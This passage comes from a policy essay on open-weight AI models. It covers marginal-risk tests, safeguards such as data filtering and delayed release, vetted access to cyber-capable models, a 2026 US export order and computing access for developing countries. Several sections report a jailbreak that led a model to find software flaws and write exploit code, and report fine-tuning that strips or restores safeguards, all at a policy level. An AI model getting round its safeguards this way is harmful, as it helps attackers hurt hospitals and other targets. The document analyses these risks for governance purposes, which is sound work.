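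Some control over a model remains after its weights are published. The largest open models are too big for most people's machines, so many users rent them from hosting companies, which can keep records and close accounts. These measures will catch careless criminals, but a government's hackers, or a gang that can afford its own chips, can run the models themselves.

### Marginal risk as a test

Some misuse would happen whether or not a developer published its model, so a fair test counts only the marginal risk that the release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Applied to criminals who lock hospitals' computers and demand a ransom, the steps are as follows:

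1. Define the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this already happens without the new model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as backups and network monitoring.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes attacks more frequent or more damaging than existing tools do.
5. Ask how easily hospitals could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

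Under this method, critics can't blame a model for information that anyone can find in a library, and developers can't use the availability of that information to excuse a model that does much more than a library can. The fourth step is usually the weakest. The Active Site trial, for instance, was too small to rule out even a fairly large effect. When the evidence is this weak, the answer depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. The Article 4 test puts it on a state that wants to ban publication, while a cautious developer might put it on itself.

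A more basic objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model raises the number of successful attacks on hospitals 5% above the previous level. No single release looks alarming, but after fourteen releases there are almost twice as many attacks. Small improvements can also multiply within one attack. If a biological attack has five difficult stages, and a model makes success at each stage 20% more likely, the chance of completing all five becomes about two and a half times as high.

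Companies can make this worse by lowering their standards together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax some of its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause makes sense for one company, since its caution would achieve little by then. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

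One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed date instead of the previous model. The fourteenth release would then fail the test, although refusing it would prevent only the last 5%. Its developer could fairly complain that it was refused because of thirteen other companies' decisions. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible test for one release, but a regulator also needs a limit on total risk and has to apply it before most of the releases have happened. No government can do this alone while developers in other countries keep publishing.

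### Precautions short of refusal

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose using a risk assessment to decide how openly to release each model, rather than simply choosing between open and closed. Some of the precautions developers have tried have worked much better than others.

The first is to test the model as an attacker would use it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology it was slightly better than the open models of the time. This kind of test is much more informative than checking whether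 the finished model refuses harmful requests. But people may find better ways to use a model after its release, so a developer should publish the weights only if the result is well below the danger threshold. OpenAI also judged its own product, and an outside body could have fewer conflicts of interest.

A second precaution is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests and much worse on questions about dangerous biology. They also resisted sustained training on the missing material for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguard.

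This is the most encouraging result so far for open models, although the models tested had only 6.9 billion weights each, and Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. A larger model might work out some of what its developer left out. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to reason, so it offers less protection against someone who already has dangerous documents. It probably can't do much about hacking, because a model learns to find software flaws largely by learning to program well, and no developer wants to remove that skill.

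Filtering has been less successful in specialised biological models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, which it published in early 2025. Later that year, Black and colleagues showed in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that outsiders could restore part of the missing ability.

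Developers could instead publish their general models and withhold only the riskiest biological ones. This would inconvenience few people, because a hospital has no use for a model that designs viral proteins, and the scientists who do need one could apply for access. Current practice is very different. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, and most of the best-performing tools with a high potential for misuse were fully open.

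The last precaution is to delay publication. A developer can run a new model on its own servers, let defenders use it to repair important software, and publish the weights some months later. Unlike the other precautions, a delay doesn't depend on a safeguard that strangers will try to remove, and the hospital network would still get its own copy eventually. Delay suits hacking better than biology, where careful filtering and withholding the specialised tools would probably work better.

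### Could a government force a developer to publish?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list releasing models as one way to share AI's benefits, alongside free services and state provision. Campaigners who want weights from an unwilling company sometimes compare them to HIV drugs, but the safety checks used for medicines don't work for published weights. A drug regulator can approve a pill once because every later pill will be the same, and it can recall a batch if patients fall ill. People who download a model can turn it into something its developer never tested, and nobody can recall the model.

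Compulsory licensing doesn't fit model weights, because it covers patents and developers protect their weights mainly as trade secrets. The TRIPS agreement deals with trade secrets separately and sets out no procedure for licensing them. In a 2021 article about Covid vaccines, Gurgula and Hull argued that governments may nevertheless compel a company to share trade secrets. No government seems to have tested that argument on an AI model.

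Competition law has come closer to requiring publication. In 2007 a European court upheld an order that Microsoft give its rivals the technical information they needed to make their servers work with Windows, even though Microsoft said the information was a trade secret. The order depended on a finding that Microsoft had abused a dominant position, and it didn't require the company to hand over its source code. A court that followed this precedent might make a dominant AI developer serve a customer on fair terms, but an order to publish its weights would go much further.

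Most countries couldn't enforce an order to publish weights, because the developers and the weights are in the United States or China. Kenya, for example, could threaten to ban OpenAI's products, but much of the harm would fall on Kenyan users. If a government seized weights from a local data centre, developers would stop storing them in that country. The United States could compel its own companies to publish, but it is unlikely to do so for Kenya's sake.

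Even a successful order would help less than it seems. Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take up about 1,100 gigabytes if each occupies one byte. Chips commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so a country would need at least fourteen to load one copy. At $25,000 each, the price implied by Solaiman and colleagues' figures, the chips alone would cost $350,000. Compression could halve that, with some loss of quality. A health ministry could afford this for one hospital network, but it would need many more chips to serve a whole country. The country also couldn't build the next version, because it would lack both the know-how and the computing power to train one.

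Secrets more often end because somebody else makes the same thing and publishes it. The Chamberlens' forceps stayed secret until a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, invented a similar pair and demonstrated it publicly in 1723, and within a decade forceps were part of ordinary medical practice. Chinese developers now publish models similar to closed American ones every few months. A government that wants open models can also pay for them on the condition that they are published. For example, Swiss universities trained Apertus on a public supercomputer and released it in 2025 with its training data documented. It was less capable than the leading models, but translating a leaflet or sorting patients' messages doesn't require a leading model.

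### Three sets of rules

The United States, the European Union and China treat open models very differently.

| | Models on the developer's servers | Newly published weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary review before release for the most capable; export controls used once to stop foreign access | American models reportedly exempt from the review |
| European Union | Full duties for general-purpose models | Less paperwork, but full duties if the model poses systemic risk |
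| China (October 2026 draft) | Foreign access through apps and websites left free | Registration or a licence if the model contains listed technology; some exports banned |

American policy has favoured publication under two presidents. In 2024 the government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised officials to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. A short-lived rule of January 2025 controlled exports of some closed models' weights but did not apply to published weights. In August 2026 the White House told companies how its voluntary reviews would work. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the rules. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), people who had seen them said that an open model might still face review after a jump in its abilities.

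Exempting open-weight models from testing is hard to defend on safety grounds, because publishing weights is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Supporters of an exemption mostly give a strategic reason. Just Security argues that most governments and universities will build on open models whatever Washington does, so limiting American models would push them to Chinese ones. This is a good argument against a ban but a poor one against a few weeks of testing. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers should reduce foreseeable risks, as closed developers should.

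The US government is much less friendly to Chinese open models. Congress has ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems, and officials have considered imposing sanctions and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has passed concerns the government's own purchases, and that a ban on downloading may be unlawful. *Bernstein* and *Junger* suggest that such a ban could violate the First Amendment, though neither settled whether weights count as speech.

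The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some of the documentation that other developers must write, though they still have to publish a summary of their training data and follow a policy on copyright. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. This is the most coherent of the three approaches, because the duties depend mainly on what a model might do. Enforcement is harder, because the European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn or recalled but can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. For open models, nearly all the benefit therefore has to come from testing before release.

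China's leaders want both openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and for "security and controllability", as Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The commerce ministry's draft export rules of 16 October aim to provide both. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover 23 AI technologies and apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through a website or app. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of large models trained on what China calls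 "core data". Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open releases, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

The hospital network could therefore keep using Chinese triage models, but a Chinese developer might need a licence to publish a model that finds software flaws. China has joined the Covenant, so it would have to justify that limit under the Article 4 test. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, and a licence is less restrictive than a ban. Vague categories such as "core data" would be harder to defend, because researchers can't easily tell in advance what they may publish.

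The draft also exempts any technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This follows the logic of marginal risk, since controlling a file anyone can download would achieve almost nothing. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final, because whatever they release by then stays exempt.

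## Who should be allowed to use a restricted model, and who decides?

A developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers can still let some people use it, but somebody has to decide who. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all made such decisions in 2026 and revised them several times.

### From fifty organisations to two hundred

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave eleven partners, all American, access to the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. They include Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and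 the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. It offered up to $100 million of free use.

OpenAI let in more people. In February, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began verifying applicants' identities and relaxing its models' refusals for those it approved. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The company wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI still writes the criteria for access, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that its best security tools required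 a further application.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. Only about 16 countries have that many inhabitants, so almost any hospital network would look unimportant by this measure. A company that makes hospital record software might reach that number if hospitals in many countries use its product.

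### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released a newer model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. As a result, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, but its other models stayed available. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early partners, including Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

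The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. The South China Morning Post (2026) reports in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* that officials also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would use such models.

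A government that thinks it has seen a working attack has serious reasons to act quickly and withhold the details. It can't spend months writing a rule, and publishing the details of a jailbreak would help others use it.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify some flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was judging its own product, but other laboratories could repeat this test.

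The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of vetted partners. Commerce lifted the rest of the Anthropic order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

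Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but harmless programming requests were also blocked more often than before.

### Defenders outside the United States

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 than the public did for Fable 5. The best-known case is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Constantin writes that the June order cut the agency off, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported early that month that ENISA had been offered access and did not yet have it, so it probably lost only the offer. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a newer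 version, 5.1, by then, but the agency still had no access to it.

The European Central Bank and euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks use every day, according to The Next Web. No European institution could see the findings, although the American bank JPMorganChase had been a partner since April. Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). A briefing can warn central banks but doesn't let them use the model to check their own systems.

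It is harder to say who received access in Africa, Latin America and Asia, because Anthropic did not name the new organisations or their countries in its June announcement. None of the launch partners it named is from those regions. The US government objected to one Asian participant, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. Semafor reported US concern that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China. The government's list of 26 June contained only American institutions.

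Two arguments support a short list of approved users. If Google fixes a flaw in its browser, people in Nairobi are as safe from it as people in New York. Each additional user of the model is also another possible source of leaks. But a short list doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or a local company's patient-record program, because American firms have no reason to check it.

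### How vetting works

Anthropic made admission much easier on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include the latest Mythos models.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
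| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration number and describe their security work. Those that want to run test attacks also need evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or an earlier test report. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test.

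Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do so that it can investigate misuse. Filters still check their requests and the model's replies, but allow more than they would for the public. In an example OpenAI gives from its own programme, a user asked for code to exploit a known flaw in some web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, or offered a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. For an approved user, the model wrote the attack code and a practice server to try it on.

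These checks are better at establishing who the users are than whose systems they are attacking. A verified researcher can lie about having permission to attack a system, and a thief can take over a verified account. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to secure their accounts, for example by replacing the digital keys to its programming interface every seven days. The records may reveal an attack, but possibly only after a victim such as a hospital has lost its data.

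The hospital network could now apply for Defense Access. It would need to meet Anthropic's account security requirements, which become stricter on 15 December. This would take some of its technicians' time, though the hospital ought to secure its accounts anyway. It could also hire a security company that has separate approval to use Claude for clients. The company's staff would then run the model, and the hospital would receive only the finished work.

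### Differential access

In a 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon argue that governments and developers should shape access to AI so that defenders gain as large an advantage as possible over attackers. They coined the term "differential access" for this strategy, which involves both withholding dangerous capabilities from attackers and delivering useful ones to defenders. They admit that restricting a model delays its other benefits, makes the developer's claims harder to check, and separates those who have access from those who don't.

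They suggest two ways to choose whom to help first. A government can start by improving the tools of cloud and security companies that already serve many customers, or it can start with the services whose failure would do most damage. Their examples of such services are energy, water, transport and communications, so a government that followed this advice might not help hospitals first. They also want developers to concentrate on abilities that help defenders more than attackers, such as writing software fixes, listing an organisation's machines and sorting security alerts.

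Access to a restricted model achieves little without staff to act on what it finds. Suppose the model reads 200 million tokens and writes 10 million to scan the hospital network's software. At the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, the scan would cost $6,250. If it listed 300 possible flaws, and a technician needed half a day to check each one and then repair it or work around it, the network's two technicians would be busy for 75 working days. During that time, nobody would look after the printers, the patient monitors or the staff's passwords.

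Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI are likely to overwhelm many organisations in the near term. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software. This will help hospitals that use such software, but the credits cover the use of Claude, not technicians' wages.

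Ee and Kraprayoon propose that developers, security companies and hospitals build the tools together and test them on a digital copy of a hospital's systems, because a faulty repair could stop equipment that patients need. Governments could promise to buy tools that work well, to give companies a reason to make them. Ee and Kraprayoon also think allied countries should get these tools and the engineers to install them, as well as access to the models. There is no good security reason to limit the tools to allies. Criminals who break into a Bolivian hospital can use its computers to attack an American one, and a finished repair is much less dangerous to share than the model that found it.

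### Would the June order pass the Article 4 test?

The United States hasn't joined the Covenant, so the Article 4 test doesn't bind it. But a state that has joined may well issue an order like the June one, and it would have to justify that order under Article 4.

The letter's legal basis was shaky. Congress has authorised export controls, and Commerce may tell a company privately that it needs a licence. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, then applied it to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether someone who types a question into a model receives an export, since the weights and code stay on the developer's servers. Officials had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives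 passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because they could help someone build a cyber weapon. This is plausible, but it is a reason to block those answers, not the whole model.

Protecting people from cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, but Article 4 also requires it to be the real one. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publicly explaining the threat and what would remove it. There is no proof that officials wanted to punish the company, but a state that must justify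 a restriction has to disclose its reasons.

Nationality is a poor guide to danger. The order covered about 96% of the world's people to stop a small number of spies and criminals. It would have barred a Kenyan doctoral student in Boston and a Japanese hospital's security team, but not an American extortionist. It also barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. Nationality is some evidence of risk, since hostile intelligence officers are usually foreigners, but they can hire an American or steal an American's account, so a nationality rule mainly stops people who obey it. A state party would have trouble reconciling such a rule with its duty to provide access to science without discrimination.

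Commerce had several narrower options. It could have limited the order to the countries named in the rule it cited, ordered Anthropic to block all security work on Fable 5 until the company had a better filter, or exempted vetted defenders immediately, as it did two weeks later. The government's best answer is that it tried something narrower first, since Sacks says it asked for a repair. It could add that a jailbreak might get around a broader filter too. That might justify suspending the model for a few days while experts checked, but it doesn't explain why the suspension had to depend on nationality.

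The order's benefit also looks small compared with its burden. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* takes the threat seriously but argues that a control works only if the capability exists in one place. GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack in two of ten attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's three, but no comparable order applied to it. However, Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it, which lessens the burden.

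An order like this would probably fail the test, mostly because it is too broad. A short suspension of the model's security functions, with written reasons and a date for review, would have had a much better chance.

### The free-speech objection

EFF, an American digital rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, thinks the order also threatened free speech. It argues that people need access to software such as AI models to express themselves, and that the government had no good reason to control one company's models but not similar ones. A company that sued on 23 June made the related argument that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade sanctions.

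The comparison with encryption code is only partly convincing. Bernstein wanted to publish a program that other cryptographers could read, whereas Fable's users see only its answers, never its code. Still, a ban on receiving information from a model could raise free-speech problems even if the model itself isn't anyone's speech. EFF's complaint about the lack of clear standards is stronger. The judges who first ruled for Bernstein objected to officials' almost unlimited discretion, and the June letter appears to reflect very similar discretion. The government lifted its order a week after the lawsuit began, which probably left the company little to sue over.

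### Four possible deciders

Companies now make most decisions about access. They know what their models can do, they can see misuse as it happens, and they can answer a simple application in two days. But they also have customers to please. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A decision about safety is also a commercial favour, because a security company that gets a powerful model early can offer a better service than a rival that doesn't. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides the new application too.

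The developer's home government may know things the company doesn't, such as which telecommunications firm works with a foreign spy agency. It can also impose the same rules on every domestic developer. However, its officials answer to their own voters, who don't include patients abroad. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest access tier with the US government, so a foreign company that wants to test its own country's power grid with that access must in effect satisfy the US government too.

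In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis doesn't think the June order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That is probably right, but Europeans lost access whatever the motive. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls will push buyers towards other countries' technology, as happened with satellites and encryption. And no American company could monitor a foreign hospital that switched to a downloadable Chinese model.

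A group of states could bargain for access together. Chatham House suggests building on an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, the UK, Japan and Kenya. Together they are valuable customers, and AI companies need their trust. The EU has already used this kind of pressure: in May a European Commission spokesman said it would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its new enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Smaller countries can't make that threat alone. But a group can only ask for a model that someone else controls, and its richer members might accept a deal that gives access only to them.

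An independent body would suit the hospital network best. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body, bringing together companies and governments, might be the right place for this security work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on testing. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days before the June order he called for mandatory tests of dangerous models by a qualified third party. Neither proposal gives outsiders a right of appeal, but an independent body could offer one. It could publish the criteria for admission, hear complaints from anyone a company or government had excluded, and reserve places for countries without the staff to apply.

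Such a body would be useless if slow, because attackers may have comparable models within four to eight months. It would do better to leave ordinary applications to the companies and decide appeals within days. It would also need to see secret evidence, since a government will sometimes have a good reason for excluding an applicant but be unable to publish it. The board that supervises medical opioids could rely on a treaty that took years to negotiate. An AI body could start sooner under American law, because the United States can compel both Anthropic and OpenAI to obey the body's rulings. But Congress would then have to let outsiders overrule American officials on a matter of national security, which it has rarely been willing to do.

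## How can computing power be shared with developing countries?

The hospital network can download a triage model without asking for permission, but it still needs chips to run the model. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and five American companies own most of them.

### Where the chips are, and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks AI chips through customs and production records. It estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries. In the UN panel's count of the 500 largest clusters, the other countries' share was only 10%, perhaps because many of their clusters are too small to be included.

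Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, counted data centres instead of chips. They estimate that the United States had 67% of AI data-centre capacity in 2024 and, based on companies' announced expansions, will have 73% by 2030. The ten largest national markets would then have 93%. AI data centres in India and Malaysia would use eight to ten times as much electricity as in 2024, but each country would still have less capacity than Britain. The count relies on public evidence, so it probably misses a good deal of China's capacity.

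People can rent chips in another country over the internet, but this has drawbacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips that AI needs. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026), Google doesn't offer its own AI chips anywhere in Africa. Firms that want the biggest systems have to send their data abroad, which brings slower responses, transit fees and extra legal work. A nurse won't notice a delay of a fraction of a second, but a ministry may object to patient records leaving the country.

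A country doesn't necessarily control the data centres built within its borders. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value. Among projects meant for AI, the American share was 56% by value. Local companies operated only 11% by value. The paper's figures are rough, because the data end in 2024 and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value.

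The nationality of a data centre's operator matters because the United States and China can both order their own companies to hand over data stored abroad. An American company running a data centre in Nairobi may therefore have to obey both the American and Kenyan governments.

### Five ways to share

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing AI's benefits: economic growth, technological self-determination, and the supplier's own geopolitical interests. A supplier that wants to win allies and customers, or to get other states to accept safety rules, has reason to prefer support it can withdraw.

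A donor with $1 million could buy 40 top-end chips at $25,000 each, with nothing left for servers, electricity or staff. It could instead rent 38 chips day and night for a year if a cloud company charged $3 an hour for each. Or it could pay for about 4,600 nurses to use a leading model for a year, at the $18 a month each that Dennis and colleagues calculated for moderate use in January 2025. Prices have fallen a lot since then, so the same money would now cover many more nurses.

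| What the donor gives | Cost | Who can switch it off | Could it support dangerous training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, plus power, cooling and repairs | Hardly anyone outside the country | Yes, if there are thousands of them |
| A regional data centre | Highest, but members share it | The operator, the host country and perhaps the operator's home country | Yes, if it is large, though members can set rules |
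| Cloud credits | Moderate, and nothing remains when they run out | The cloud company, its government or the donor | Yes, if generous, but the company can watch for it |
| Cheaper use of finished models | Lowest for each user | The developer, its government or the donor | No, though users may misuse the model itself |
| Cash | Whatever the donor chooses | The donor can stop future payments | Only if the recipient spends it on compute |

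Forty chips are far too few to train a leading model. In training, a chip of this kind does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 40 of them would take about 20 years to reach 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Four thousand chips would take about ten weeks. But 40 are more than enough to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, or to use one to attack other people's networks.

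A fixed limit on chips would also become less effective over time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, 500 chips could do in two years what 4,000 do today. The same paper estimates that a frontier-scale cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, but argues that a determined state can always build last year's model.

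Several countries could share one computing centre, as European physicists share the particle accelerators at CERN. Sharing would keep expensive chips busy, since researchers could use them at night, when clinics need them less. Members could also put the centre where electricity is clean and water is plentiful. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that one cluster of 1,024 chips in the United Arab Emirates, where water is scarce, uses 34.3 million litres of it a year. Kenya's project did much less environmental damage but also provided much less computing. The main weakness of a shared centre is that its host could put its own users first in an emergency, as India did with vaccines in 2021.

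Cloud credits let a donor start small and adjust. The credits can pay for bare machines, which suit skilled engineers, or for ready-made tools, which suit a hospital better and are easier to restrict to ordinary uses. When the credits run out, the recipient has to pay full price or move its systems elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues warn against deals that require the recipient to use only the donor's cloud.

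Developers could also charge less for finished models in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. People in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount, but a developer could largely prevent this by selling discounted access to health ministries and universities instead of individuals.

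Cash lets people decide whether they need AI more than clean water. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. OpenAI had a similar plan, which capped investors' returns and directed any excess to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. A promise like this needs to be legally binding before the companies make the profits.

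### Is cheap electricity enough?

Some developing countries have cheap power and hope to export computing. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper published in July, Lokshin (2026) tests whether this could work, using a trade model of 85 countries. The model first calculates the cost of producing an hour of computing in each country, correcting for energy subsidies. It then adds a cost for distance, since remote computers respond more slowly, and a "sovereignty premium" for buyers' distrust of the country that hosts their data.

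Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost of producing computing power and sells at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. A small disadvantage in regulation, finance or trust can cancel out a country's cost advantage. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract much more investment despite their middling costs.

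Expensive loans can outweigh the savings from cheap electricity. A local operator that pays ten percentage points more for capital than a big cloud company from a rich country spends an extra $0.29 per chip-hour. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers, which is about $0.07 per chip-hour.

Lokshin concludes that a lack of credibility holds these countries back. They need stable rules, enforceable data protection, reliable power contracts and good relations with their customers' governments. This fits the pattern of investment, but trust is much harder to measure than electricity, and the result depends on how large a premium buyers demand. The conclusion also concerns exports, and a data centre that serves a hospital in its own country doesn't need to win the trust of foreign customers.

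The finding about finance applies to both. An interest rate ten percentage points higher adds $10 million to the first year's interest on a $100 million loan. A development bank that guaranteed the loan could save a regional centre much of that, and the guarantee would cost the bank little unless the project failed.

In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), written to help democracies compete for data centres, the speed of getting a power connection matters most, ahead of energy prices and tax breaks. Delay is expensive because AI chips lose value quickly, even when unused.

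### Internet access, skills and data

People in countries that own few chips can still use AI heavily. Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, produced over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). But the World Bank finds that adoption is still very limited in low-income countries.

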